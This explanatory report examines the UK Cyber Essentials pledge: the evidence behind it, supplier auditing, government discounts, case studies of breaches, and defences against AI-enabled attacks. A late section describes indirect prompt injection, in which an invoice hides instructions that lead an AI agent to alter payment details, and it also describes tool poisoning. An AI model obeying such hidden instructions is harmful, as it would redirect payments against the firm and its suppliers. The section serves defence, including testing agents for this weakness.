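In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that "we can now prove" Cyber Essentials works. Her evidence, in the UK Government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, was that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance.

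The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, according to Anne W. It compares organisations with and without the certificate. Anne W does not give the number of organisations or the period covered, or say whether the figure is adjusted for organisations' size and industry.

Better-run firms are almost certainly more likely to seek certification. A director who applies is also more likely to train staff, keep backups and replace old equipment. But some firms apply because they hold sensitive data or have already been attacked, and they may face a higher risk than average, which would make the certificate look less effective than it is.

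Self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92% gap in claims. If 5% of uncertified organisations claimed in a year, for example, only 0.4% of certified ones would. Even if the certified organisations were careful enough that only 2.5% would have claimed without the controls, the controls would still have cut their claims by 84%.

Differences in insurance may matter more. Certified firms get a small policy automatically, and some will forget they have it or decide their loss is not worth a claim. Uncertified firms with cyber insurance have usually chosen and paid for it, so they know to claim. If the 92% figure compares these two groups, part of it reflects how firms use insurance rather than differences in attacks. The insurer could settle this by publishing claim rates for firms of similar size with similar policies.

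### The figure from St James's Place

In the pledge's information pack, the UK government tells firms that "some organisations" that required third parties to have Cyber Essentials saw incidents fall by up to 80%. The claim's link leads to a single company, the wealth manager St James's Place.

St James's Place sells its financial products through more than 2,800 independent advice businesses, from one-person firms to some with over 300 staff. In 2023 it began requiring all of them to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, and it got more than 1,600 through the process in six months. Matthew Smith, its divisional director of cyber security, told IASME that incidents among these businesses had since fallen by around 80%.

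This compares one network before and after a change. It has an advantage over the insurance figure because the advice businesses had no choice, so the fall can't be explained by better-run businesses choosing to take part. National trends also explain little of the fall, since the share of all UK businesses reporting a breach or attack in the Breaches Survey dropped by only about a seventh between 2023/24 and 2024/25.

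But St James's Place did much more than require a certificate. Its security team gave briefings around the country, ran webinars and training, and set up a website about the programme, all with visible support from the chief executive. Some of the improvement may have come from staff learning to recognise fraudulent emails. The company had no comparison group that received the training without the certificate. Smith also did not say what counted as an incident or how many there were before and after. A fall from 50 to 10 would be much weaker evidence than a fall from 5,000 to 1,000.

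The choice of company also introduces selection bias. IASME, which runs the scheme, published the interview as a success story and would be unlikely to feature a company whose programme had achieved nothing.

The government does not mention that St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus, which Smith said gave far more assurance than the basic certificate would have done because it includes an independent audit. The pledge concerns the basic certificate, so this evidence does not show that a signatory requiring only that of its suppliers would see an 80% fall.

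### What the evaluations found

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned, is the most thorough official study of whether the scheme works, but its best-known results are opinions. Of the certified organisations surveyed, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats and 80% thought the controls reduced their risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. Organisations that have paid and worked for a certificate have some reason to think well of it, and they cannot easily know about attacks the controls prevented.

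Computer Weekly reports that the survey had 606 respondents, including some organisations that had never held the certificate. Certified organisations rated their worry about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for those never certified. DSIT explains the gap by saying that certification makes people more aware of the risks, but it could equally be that worried firms are more likely to apply. Either way, the two groups differ in more than their technical controls, so a simple comparison of their insurance claims is hard to interpret.

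The evaluation also cites a 2015 Lancaster University test in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. This is better evidence about the controls themselves because it does not depend on which firms choose to apply for certification. However, it shows only how well the controls work when properly in place, not how many certified firms keep them in place all year or how often an attacker would find the remaining 1%. The test also predates AI models that can search a company's systems for hours.

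On this evidence, the controls probably reduce ordinary attacks, perhaps by a lot. A board can reasonably require the certificate as a minimum for suppliers, but it should not use the 80% or 92% figure to calculate how much risk it has removed.

### How many firms hold the certificate

DCMS counted 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to 30 June 2026, of which 46,245 were Cyber Essentials and 15,185 were Plus. Every organisation with Plus also has a basic certificate, so the total counts it twice. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) explains that 46,245 is a better figure for the number of certified organisations, though even that is too high because a large organisation may hold several certificates for different networks.

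The 46,245 certificates are equivalent to less than 1% of the UK's roughly 5.5 million private businesses, but most of those businesses have no employees. CyberSmart, which sells certification and has signed the pledge, instead compares the certificates with the 1.4 million businesses that have employees.

| Size of business | Certificates | Of which also Plus | UK businesses | Certificates per 100 businesses |
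|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 16,555 | 4,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4 |
| Small | 16,237 | 4,801 | 220,085 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 9,151 | 3,679 | 38,435 | 23.8 |
| Large | 4,302 | 2,150 | 8,335 | 51.6 |
| All | 46,245 | 15,185 | 1,417,730 | 3.3 |

The last column probably overstates the share of businesses with a certificate, because charities and public bodies can also get certified but are not included in the count of businesses. The table therefore does not show that half of all large companies are certified.

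The scheme is growing quickly from this low base. The number of basic certificates issued rose by almost 20% in a year. About 73% of them were renewals, and the number of new certificates rose from about 9,600 to 12,400. Roughly 85% to 90% of certificates are renewed each quarter, although the latest quarter's rate was the lowest in two years.

Customers already drive part of the demand. In the past year, applicants gave a commercial or government contract as the reason for about 11,000 certificates, or 24% of the total. Another 40% said they wanted to give their customers confidence, and some of those may have faced customer pressure that was not written into a contract. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that no organisation had sought the certificate over the same year because a customer asked for it, but this appears to be a misreading.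 The answer "required by a customer" fell to zero in 2024, probably because IASME removed it from the form.

### The £90 million and the 75% discount

When Jarvis announced the pledge in April 2026, he also promised £90 million over three years to improve cyber resilience. According to DSIT, the money goes through existing government and NCSC schemes, with a focus on smaller businesses and on priority sectors such as NHS suppliers. It is partly intended to help organisations with basic measures such as Cyber Essentials.

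On 3 November the government announced two more specific offers. The first, the £2.4 million First Step Fund, takes 75% off the price of a basic certificate. It is open to UK businesses with fewer than 250 employees that have not held the certificate in the past four years. EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026) lists the fees before and after the discount, excluding VAT.

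| Employees | Standard fee | Discounted fee | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | £320 | £80 | £240 |
| 10 to 49 | £440 | £110 | £330 |
| 50 to 249 | £500 | £125 | £375 |

The government expects about 6,000 firms to benefit. It processes applications in the order they arrive and will close the fund in March 2027, or sooner if the money runs out, so an eligible firm should apply early. The discount applies only to a first certificate, so a firm should budget for the full fee when it renews.

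The discount saves a firm at most £375 on the fee, although DCMS's headline said it could save businesses thousands. Any larger saving would have to come from avoiding an attack, and the press release relies on KPMG's doubtful average cost of £195,000 per attack.

The second offer is free certification for suppliers of pledge signatories. *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the government has set aside up to £7 million until March 2029 and expects to help about 8,000 firms. That is an average of up to £875 per firm, enough to pay the fee and leave several hundred pounds for a Cyber Advisor. For a small firm with no IT staff, the adviser's time may be worth more than the fee. Signatories must guide the suppliers they nominate through the application, and the grant pays only for a first certificate.

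It isn't clear whether the two offers come out of the £90 million, but they would account for about a tenth of it. Together they would reach 14,000 firms, around 1% of businesses with employees. They will add fewer than 14,000 certificates, because some of those firms would have applied at full price. Organisations gained more than 12,000 new certificates in the year before the discount existed.

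The First Step Fund could also produce better evidence about the certificate. If the fund runs out of money, DCMS could compare firms that applied too late with similar firms that got the discount, and see how many in each group suffered an attack over the next two years. Because both groups would have wanted the certificate, this would remove much of the self-selection that weakens the insurance figure.

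## Checking suppliers and deciding which must be certified

Signatories promise to check all their suppliers for Cyber Essentials, but they choose which suppliers must have it. The UK government's declaration provides for a "comprehensive audit" of the entire supply chain and then a "risk-based approach". Jarvis left out that choice in his April speech, telling firms to "demand that your suppliers are Cyber Essentials certified". The government's May press release also left it out.

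A board could decide to require no supplier to hold the certificate, but it would then need some other "adequate assurance" about every supplier. The declaration does not define "adequate". A board can reasonably exempt a whole group, such as caterers with no access to the firm's systems, and record a short reason. For a payroll company, it should want evidence that the certificate's five controls are in place.

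It is also unclear how far the "entire supply chain" extends. A firm often doesn't know who its suppliers buy from. A workable reading is that the audit covers all direct suppliers, plus any subcontractors that the most important of them depend on.

### Why signatories need no certificate of their own

A signatory can require suppliers to have the certificate without holding it itself. The UK government says this action is meant to raise basic security across UK supply chains, and that signatories should have controls suited to their own risks. It encourages signatories to get certified too, but Jamie MacColl of RUSI told The Record that many large companies already hold certificates covering many more controls.

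A small supplier may fairly ask why it must pay for a certification its much larger customer does not have. If the customer holds a broader certificate, that only partly answers the objection. IASME's *Supply Chain Assurance* points out that other certifications do not necessarily show that a firm has these technical controls. IASME has an interest in saying so, but a certificate for good security management doesn't by itself prove that every laptop has the latest updates.

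The NCSC's guide for buyers, the *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook*, suggests that uncertified firms tell suppliers they are working towards the certificate themselves and that this may take time. That will persuade suppliers only if it is true, so a signatory should tell them when it expects to be certified.

### Listing suppliers and searching for certificates

The NCSC and DSIT published the playbook in December 2025. Its seven steps run from assessing risks to monitoring who has the certificate, and the firm needs a full list of suppliers before it can do any of them properly. The accounts department's record of everyone the firm paid in the past year is a good start, though it will miss free online services. For each supplier, staff should note its registered name, what it does, what data it holds, whether it can log in to the firm's systems and when its contract ends.

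The firm then checks the list with the Supplier Check Tool. IASME verifies each organisation before giving it access and charges an annual fee, which the government does not mention in the pledge's information pack. A signatory should therefore apply soon after signing and ask how much the fee is.

Users upload a spreadsheet of up to 5,000 company names or certificate numbers. The results show which suppliers hold Cyber Essentials or Cyber Essentials Plus, and users can check what each certificate covers. According to IASME, the results also include certificates that expired in the previous 12 months. This is useful because a supplier whose certificate expired last month may need only a reminder, while one that has never applied may need months of work.

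IASME's *Terms of Use* allow users to upload only companies, limited liability partnerships and registered charities to the tool. The search will therefore miss a freelance IT contractor who trades as an individual, even one who has the signatory's administrator password. Staff will have to ask such suppliers directly or look them up one at a time in IASME's public *Certificate Search*.

The data may also be wrong or out of date, so IASME tells users to rely mainly on a copy of the certificate from the supplier. If the search finds nothing, the next step is to ask the supplier, which may be certified under another name.

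Two of the tool's terms make the pledge harder to keep. Users must not disclose their search results unless the law requires it, but signatories have to publish a yearly update. Even an overall figure such as "34% of our suppliers are certified" might count as disclosure. A firm that wants to publish one should get IASME's agreement first, or calculate the figure from certificates its suppliers have sent. The terms also bar companies that issue Cyber Essentials certificates from using the tool, so a signatory that issues them cannot keep its promise to register unless IASME makes an exception.

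### Sorting suppliers and setting requirements

The amount a firm spends with a supplier is a poor guide to the risk. A landlord may be its most expensive supplier and have no access to its data, while a two-person IT company can have access to everything. The NCSC advises buyers to consider whether a breach at the supplier would disrupt their operations, damage their reputation, have serious financial or legal consequences, or put staff or customers in danger. In practice, a firm can sort most suppliers by asking what an attacker could reach through them and how long it could operate without them.

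The playbook leaves the groups and requirements to each firm. A medium-sized company might choose these:

| Group | Example | Certificate | Other assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The company that runs its IT | Cyber Essentials Plus, covering the systems used for this customer | Results of a recovery test, and names of important subcontractors |
| Holds personal data | A payroll company | Cyber Essentials | Where it keeps the data, when it deletes it and how fast it reports a breach |
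| Low risk | A caterer | None, but encouraged | Confirmation that it has no access to systems or data |

The last column matters because the certificate alone is not enough for many suppliers, as the UK government accepts. In its policy for public bodies, the government says that Cyber Essentials does not assure the particular products or services a supplier sells. A software company can keep its own laptops secure and still sell vulnerable software. Buyers can ask such a company whether it follows the Software Security Code of Practice, a voluntary set of principles that the government's *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* promotes.

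### Contracts, refusals and overseas suppliers

In the NCSC's experience, encouraging suppliers to get certified has limited effect, and buyers that want a significant improvement need to require the certificate. For new contracts, a firm can make the certificate a condition of bidding or give extra marks to bidders that have it. For existing suppliers, the easiest time to add the requirement is when the contract is renewed.

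A certificate lasts 12 months and a contract may last three years, so the contract should require the supplier to renew the certificate every year as well as to obtain it. The contract should also name the systems that the certificate must cover, give the customer a right to audit, and state whether subcontractors need certificates and what happens if the supplier's certificate lapses. Ending the contract at once could hurt the customer more than the supplier, so the customer might allow 30 days for renewal and suspend the supplier's access to its systems if the certificate has still not been renewed.

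A fixed date helps suppliers plan. The Ministry of Defence has asked all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of its own scheme, Defence Cyber Certification, by 31 December 2026. According to Defence Digital's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), this level includes holding Cyber Essentials for all business-critical systems within scope. The ministry also wants its partners to set suitable deadlines for subcontractors. Signing the pledge does not replace the defence certificate, so a defence supplier that signs has to deal with both.

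If a supplier refuses to get certified, the buyer should find out why. Small suppliers may lack money or expertise, which the buyer can provide. Some large ones hold another certificate and can show that it covers the same five controls. A global cloud company is unlikely to change its contract for one customer, but it may publish independent audit reports. If the supplier offers no good evidence, the buyer can give it less data or access, look for a replacement, or ask its own board to accept the risk until a set date.

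Official advice on overseas suppliers is less clear. IASME says that organisations in any country can get the certificate. The NCSC describes the scheme as UK-centred and advises customers to ask suppliers for the controls and verify them in their own way. The government likewise suggests that suppliers demonstrate equivalent controls. A buyer can accept either the certificate or independent evidence, but a critical supplier's signed statement that it has the controls would be weak assurance.

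### Reporting to the board: an invented example

Suppose a firm has 1,000 suppliers, of which 60 are critical, 240 hold personal data and 700 are low risk. The firm searches and finds that 130 are certified. It decides to require the certificate from the critical suppliers and those that hold personal data.

| Group | Suppliers | Certified now | New certificates needed | Certified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
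| Critical | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 | 60 (100%) |
| Personal data | 240 | 60 (25%) | 180 | 240 (100%) |
| Low risk | 700 | 40 (6%) | 0 | 40 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 210 | 340 (34%) |

The overall percentage would mislead the board by making the firm's progress look smaller than it is. It starts at 13%, when half the critical suppliers already have the certificate, and reaches only 34% once every supplier that could do the firm serious harm is certified.

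Judging progress by the total also gives the firm a reason to start with the suppliers that are easiest to persuade, rather than those that pose the most risk. If it instead persuaded 210 of its low-risk suppliers to get certified, overall coverage would again be 34%, but 30 critical suppliers and 180 that hold personal data would still have no certificate. If the firm bought a business with 500 uncertified low-risk suppliers, its coverage would drop from 34% to 23%, even though nothing had become less safe.

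The timetable depends on when contracts come up for renewal. If they last three years and the renewal dates are evenly spread, about 60 of the 180 uncertified data suppliers will reach renewal in the first year. The firm should negotiate with the 30 critical suppliers straight away rather than wait for renewal. By its first annual update, 90 more suppliers could be certified, bringing overall coverage to 22%, with all the critical suppliers and half of those holding personal data certified.

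The directors therefore need figures for each group and the name of every critical supplier that has no certificate. For each of these suppliers, the report should say why it has none, what other evidence the firm has obtained, who is responsible and when the exemption ends. The board promised to judge whether its exemptions fit its risk appetite, and it cannot do that from "13%" alone.

### What certification would have stopped at Advanced

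Cyber Essentials Plus could have prevented the 2022 attack on Advanced, the NHS software supplier, but a customer could easily have misread the certificate Advanced held. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the company's corporate IT was certified before the attack, but the separate environment that ran its health and care products was not. A customer that asked whether Advanced had the certificate could have received a truthful yes without learning that it didn't cover the systems holding patient records.

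The attacker logged in to Staffplan, one of those products, at 8.50pm on 2 August with a valid username and password. About five and a half hours later, the attacker probably used the ZeroLogon vulnerability to gain administrator control. The ransomware started at 2.05am on 4 August, 29 hours after the first login, and infected about 395 machines. Advanced took systems offline to contain the damage, which left 658 customers without products they relied on.

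| Measure | What happened | Would certifying these systems have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Advanced had a working version in 2021 but had not added it to Staffplan | Probably, by blocking the first login |
| Prompt patching | The patch had been available for two years, against a limit of 14 days | Probably, by closing the likely route to administrator control |
| Malware protection | The attacker turned off the antivirus software | Not much by that stage |
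| Regular vulnerability scans | Advanced scanned its corporate systems but hardly scanned these | Not directly, as scanning is not one of the five controls |
| Recovery | Customers waited between 18 and 284 days, depending on the product | No, as the certificate does not require backups |

Certifying the right systems would therefore probably have stopped this attack near the start, provided that Advanced had kept the controls in place. It might not have done so, because the company had no accurate record of its patching, according to the ICO. Even a Plus audit, which tests only a sample of systems, could have missed an unpatched server.

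Two other products, which handled about 95% of the personal data in the health and care environment, did have multi-factor authentication. This gave little protection, because the attacker got in through Staffplan and could then reach the whole environment. If one unsecured system connects to the rest, a supplier may be almost as exposed as if it had secured none of them.

Advanced said it had held back on multi-factor authentication because it believed customers did not want it. Some customers' staff, such as part-time cleaners, had no work device to use it on. The ICO did not accept this reason, and Advanced could not show that customers had objected before the attack. Buyers can prevent suppliers from making the same excuse by asking them to switch on multi-factor authentication for the buyers' own employees.

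Buyers should also ask which certificate covers the servers that run the product they are buying. Most certificates will cover them, since more than 90% of organisations certify everything, according to the NCSC. Exceptions are probably more common among large suppliers with several separate networks, and these suppliers are often the critical ones.

### Where supplier checks go wrong

Having the five controls matters less in some attacks on suppliers. In 2023, attackers got into Capita through a malicious file, took over an administrator account and moved across eight separate parts of its network, according to Slaughter and May's *Preventing core technical failures*. Malware protection might have blocked the file, but the certificate helps less once an intruder is moving through the network. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists lessons that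 include sharing the results of penetration tests (simulated attacks) across the whole organisation and checking how contracts divide responsibility for data. The certificate covers neither, so a buyer has to ask its critical suppliers about both.

Subcontractors are harder to check. A payroll company may be certified while the printer that produces its payslips is not, and the buyer can look up the printer in the Supplier Check Tool only if they know its name. IASME's *From pledge to practice*, citing the Breaches Survey, reports that only 6% of businesses review the risks in their wider supply chain. A signatory can ask each critical supplier which subcontractors hold the signatory's data or can log in to its systems, and look them up too. Requiring every subcontractor to be certified would cost far more and mostly affect businesses that pose little risk.

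Small suppliers pay much of the cost of certification. Tracey Hannan-Jones of the consultancy UBDS Digital told SC Media that those selling to signatories may soon need the certificate to do business, and that many have small IT budgets and no security specialists. In the invented example, extending the requirement to the other 660 low-risk suppliers would together cost them at least £211,000 a year, based on the lowest standard fee of £320 each. The buyer would gain very little, because those suppliers hold none of its data and cannot reach its systems.

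The NCSC lists help that customers can buy for their suppliers, including vouchers towards the certification fee and extra time with a Cyber Advisor at £120 an hour. A signatory would spend £30,000 to give 50 small suppliers five hours each, but it can first nominate eligible suppliers for the government's free certification.

The certificate can also save suppliers work. Suppliers with several large customers often fill in a nearly identical security questionnaire for each one. According to a UK government policy paper, a group of leading UK banks and building societies agreed to make more use of Cyber Essentials partly so that suppliers could show them all the same evidence. Suppliers save time only if customers then drop the questions that the certificate already covers. If a signatory requires the certificate but keeps its old questionnaire, its suppliers have to pay for certification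 and still answer the same questions.

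## Defending against AI-enabled attacks beyond the three actions

A firm can sign the pledge, train its directors, join Early Warning and audit its suppliers, yet still take a fortnight to install urgent patches. In May, ministers warned that traditional protections alone were no longer enough, and two days later the data protection regulator, the ICO, took the same position. Its *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) advises firms to build layers of defence, so that if one control fails, others contain the damage.

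The ICO says none of its advice is new, but much of it goes further than Cyber Essentials. In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis also directed smaller organisations to the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit and large ones to its Cyber Assessment Framework, which is more demanding than Cyber Essentials and now explicitly covers AI threats.

For most firms, a sensible order is to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, limit how far an intruder can spread, confirm sensitive requests through a second channel, prepare to recover from an attack, and control their own AI tools. The first two close the routes that attackers used most in 2026. A firm that has never restored its systems from a backup should do that before anything else, because one successful attack could otherwise put it out of business.

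### Expose less to the internet

Reducing exposure comes before patching because it also protects against flaws that have no patch yet. In the Risky Business podcast interview *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argued that patching faster would help organisations only to a limited extent. Another NCSC official, Chichester, said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, "We can't patch everything."

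The first step is to list all the firm's systems that can be reached from the internet, including websites, remote-access gateways, cloud storage and factory equipment. The addresses registered for Early Warning are a useful start, but they may leave out forgotten test systems and cloud services. Someone should then scan the firm's systems from outside, as an attacker would, and compare the results with the list.

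Each system needs a named owner who can explain why outsiders must reach it. If nobody can, the firm should turn it off. If only employees use it, the firm can put it behind a gateway that requires multi-factor authentication. The gateway then becomes an attractive target, so it should be among the first things the firm patches. Software that its maker no longer supports should come off the internet. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations open to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

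Passwords and access keys in public code or shared documents also expose the firm to attack. It should replace any it finds, since deleting the text won't stop anyone who has already copied them.

To test this, a manager can put a harmless, empty server online without telling the security team and see how long they take to notice. If they take a month, the firm's list could be a month out of date. An organisation's "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker could try to get in through, is also among the key factors the ICO weighs when it considers enforcement after a breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Publishes Five-Step Plan to Counter Emerging AI-Powered Attacks*.

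### Patch in hours where it matters most

On 1 May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of updates for vulnerabilities that AI is helping people find. Its *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) describes the updates as addressing decades of technical debt, the accumulated flaws and shortcuts in old software. According to SQ Magazine, the agency expected the wave to affect open-source software, commercial products and online services. Suppliers of online services normally install the patches themselves, leaving a firm to patch its own devices and servers.

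The 14-day Cyber Essentials limit for installing updates is too long for the most exposed systems. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) reports that the NCSC recommended five days for internet-facing services and 14 only for internal systems.

The difference matters a great deal when attackers move quickly. The table below follows a serious flaw in a remote-access gateway from the day its maker releases a patch. It assumes attackers start using the flaw one or two days later. For illustration, the last column assumes one such flaw appears every month.

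| What the firm does | Exposed if attacks start after one day | Exposed if attacks start after two days | Exposed over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on day 14 | 13 days | 12 days | 144 to 156 days |
| Patches on day 5 | 4 days | 3 days | 36 to 48 days |
| Blocks access within 24 hours, patches on day 14 | None from the internet | None from the internet | None from the internet |
| Patches within 12 hours | None | None | None |

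A firm that patches 14 days after an update's release complies with Cyber Essentials but is open to attack for about two-fifths of the year. Patching 5 days after release cuts that exposure by around 70% to 75%.

The third row shows what a firm can do if it cannot install a patch quickly. The Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* similarly gives the department's software teams 14 days to fix a critical problem but requires them to reduce the risk within 24 hours. For a gateway, this might mean turning off the affected feature or allowing connections only from known addresses. Blocking access gives the firm more time to patch but does not replace patching, because an intruder already inside the network could still use the flaw.

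None of these responses helps if attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out. A patch also doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in, so a firm that patches after attacks have begun should search the system for signs of an intruder.

A small team cannot treat every update as an emergency. Whitehouse advised patching devices at the edge of the network first and then working inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, went further in June when it told federal agencies to stop ranking vulnerabilities by severity label alone, according to Steelwise's *Patching by severity is over*. Agencies must now consider, among other things, whether the internet can reach the affected system and whether attackers are known to be using the flaw.

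Whether criminals are using a flaw and whether they can reach it from the internet are better guides to what to patch first than the severity score behind the Cyber Essentials rule. Suppose a firm's public web server has a flaw that scores 6.5 out of 10 and that criminals are using, while a machine with no internet connection has a flaw that scores 9. The firm should patch the web server first, although the Cyber Essentials deadline may apply only to the other machine.

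The main argument against patching within hours is that a faulty update can stop the business. The NCSC recommends updating by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. On other systems, a firm can reduce the risk by updating in stages. With 500 laptops, it might update 25 in the morning, check that staff can still work, and update the rest in the afternoon.

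A firm can test how quickly it patches by timing its last three urgent updates to internet-facing systems. It should measure each one from the vendor's release until the last affected device was patched, because an average across devices would hide a single forgotten gateway that an attacker could use.

### Limit how far an intruder can spread

At Advanced, the attacker got in through one product and could then reach the company's whole health and care environment. AI models can now spread through some networks unaided, which makes internal barriers more important.

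The ICO recommends "least privilege", which means giving each person, system and application only the access it needs. Firms should regularly review accounts with extra powers and remove access as soon as nobody needs it. They should also divide the network, using internal firewalls to block unnecessary connections, such as those from a receptionist's laptop to the payroll database or the backup server.

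For higher-risk environments, the NCSC recommends privileged access workstations, which are computers that administrators use only to manage other systems, never for email or browsing. Firms that share data with defence or intelligence bodies may also need stricter barriers between networks, which the NCSC covered in new guidance in May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

Such a computer did not protect the Zero Energy network, but barriers are much more effective if somebody notices an intruder trying to get past them. The ICO suggests watching for unusual logins, unexpected data transfers and abnormal requests between programs. Someone must also be on duty outside office hours, with authority to disconnect a server without first getting a director's approval. Many small firms will have to buy this service from an outside provider.

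The best test is to give a penetration tester an ordinary employee's laptop and login. The firm records which systems the tester reached and how long staff took to cut off the connection. If the tester can delete the backups, the firm should fix that first. If nobody reacts until the next morning, an attack as fast as the quickest one in Zero Energy would already have finished.

### Confirm payments and password resets through a second channel

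Criminals can now use AI to imitate a colleague's voice or appear as them on video. The ICO warns that criminals may pose as IT staff or other employees to persuade someone to reset a password or grant access. The same trick works for payments, such as when a caller who sounds like the finance director asks for an urgent transfer.

Training staff to spot fakes is worth doing, but it will become less effective as the fakes improve. A fixed procedure is safer because it works even if the imitation is perfect:

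- **Changes to bank details.** Staff ring the supplier on a number they already hold, never one from the message asking for the change.
- **Large or unusual payments.** Two people approve the payment, and one of them contacts the person who requested it through a separate route.
- **Password resets.** The help desk ends the call and rings back on the number in the personnel records. For an administrator's account, a manager who knows the person also confirms the request face to face or on a call that the manager makes.

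The second channel must be one the attacker is unlikely to control. Replying to a suspicious email doesn't count, because a criminal who has taken over the mailbox will answer. Joining a video call through a link the caller sent doesn't count either. The rules must also apply to senior people, since a chief executive who demands exceptions makes it easier for an impostor to demand them too.

A firm can test the procedure by having someone pose as a director and ask the help desk for an urgent reset, then ask accounts to change a supplier's bank details. Staff pass if they make the check, even if they believe the caller. Directors should agree to the test beforehand and make clear that nobody will get into trouble for delaying a genuine request.

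### Keep an offline backup and practise using it

Backups are not part of Cyber Essentials, but Kendall and Jarvis list missing backups among the simple weaknesses that most successful attacks exploit. Backups are not enough if an intruder can delete them, and ransomware gangs have good reason to do so.

At least one backup should be offline or in a system that the firm's ordinary administrator accounts cannot change. The firm should also keep several older versions, because an intruder may have been present for weeks before the attack and the latest backup may include malicious software. It needs to back up settings and user accounts as well as files, because an order database is little use if nobody can log in to it. The ICO adds that contact details and critical documents should be available offline.

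Recovery often takes longer than managers expect. Copying 20 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 44 hours, and staff must then check the data and reconnect systems. A retailer that can survive only 24 hours without orders would need a faster connection, a standby system or a plan to restore the ordering data first. Backup frequency also matters, because a retailer that backs up its data only once a night could lose a whole day's orders in an evening attack.

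When the firm tests a restoration, it should assume the attacker has taken over the main administrator account. Staff then work on clean machines with only the offline copy and printed instructions. They pass if a real user can complete a task, such as placing an order, within the board's time limit. Osborne Clarke reports that the NCSC has asked organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health to plan how to keep essential services running during recovery.

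Backups don't stop criminals from threatening to publish stolen data. The only complete protection is not to hold the data. The ICO advises firms to collect and keep only the personal data they need. Following this advice, for example by deleting the records of customers who left years ago, also helps defend against extortion.

### Control the firm's own AI tools and agents

Firms can also create new openings for attackers by using AI. The clearest example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an invoice might contain invisible instructions to change a supplier's bank details. An AI agent that processes the invoice and can edit payment records may follow them, without anyone having stolen a password. The ICO also warns of "tool poisoning", where the hidden instructions are in the descriptions of the tools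 an agent uses.

In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published guidance on AI agents. According to Osborne Clarke, they recommended starting with separate, low-risk tasks, restricting each agent's access and giving it temporary credentials. Firms should also work out in advance how an agent might go wrong and how they would respond. A person always remains accountable for the agent's actions.

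A firm must first find out which tools its staff already use and what those tools can reach. The invoice agent could safely be allowed to read invoices and draft changes, with an employee approving each change through the normal payment checks. If the agent handles high-risk personal data, the ICO expects a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. The ICO also tells firms to follow the government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice.

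Staff can test an AI agent by hiding a harmless instruction in a document and seeing whether the agent follows it. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of safety, since different wording might work. It is more useful to assume that an attacker will eventually take control of the agent, and to check what the attacker could then do with it. Staff should also practise withdrawing the agent's access and time how long that takes.

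### What defensive AI has found, and who can use it

The models that worry ministers have also found many software flaws before criminals could use them. Wiggin's *Cyber Security*, a law firm's note on the ministers' letter, reports that Anthropic's Mythos could detect flaws in "every major web browser" and in operating systems. Anthropic therefore limited access to selected users in April instead of releasing the model generally. That month, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which offers its more capable tools to approved defenders.

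This gave large software makers time to fix their products, and firms that use those products benefit even without access to the models. Firms that depend on old in-house software or a small specialist supplier are in a weaker position. Perhaps nobody with access to the strongest models has examined that software. As open models improve, criminals will be able to examine any part of it they can reach or copy. When a firm renews a contract with such a supplier, it should ask whether the supplier uses AI to look for flaws and how quickly it fixes them.

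A guest commentary for RUSI argues that defenders will need these tools because human experts cannot simply replace them. It predicts that many organisations will rely on products from the leading AI companies, and warns that government, defence and critical infrastructure should not become dependent on them. Dependence could also be a problem for an ordinary business, whose monitoring might stop working if an AI company withdrew a model.

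AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes three defensive uses of AI: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. Fully automatic responses are the riskiest of these for a business. A firm might let an AI tool automatically disconnect one suspicious laptop but require a person to approve shutting down the ordering system. The ICO also wants human oversight of defensive AI.

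The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a pilot that used AI models to look for flaws in the government's own public code. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that people still have to decide which findings matter, review them and produce patches, and that AI must not overwhelm the people doing this work. The centre plans a second phase that will include more departments, more models and code that is not public.

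Businesses have the same problem with the resulting patches. A team that spends two hours testing each urgent update needs 20 hours a month for ten updates and 80 hours for 40, which is about half of one employee's working month. Turning on automatic updates for ordinary laptops and phones would free time to test updates for the servers and gateways where a mistake could stop the business.

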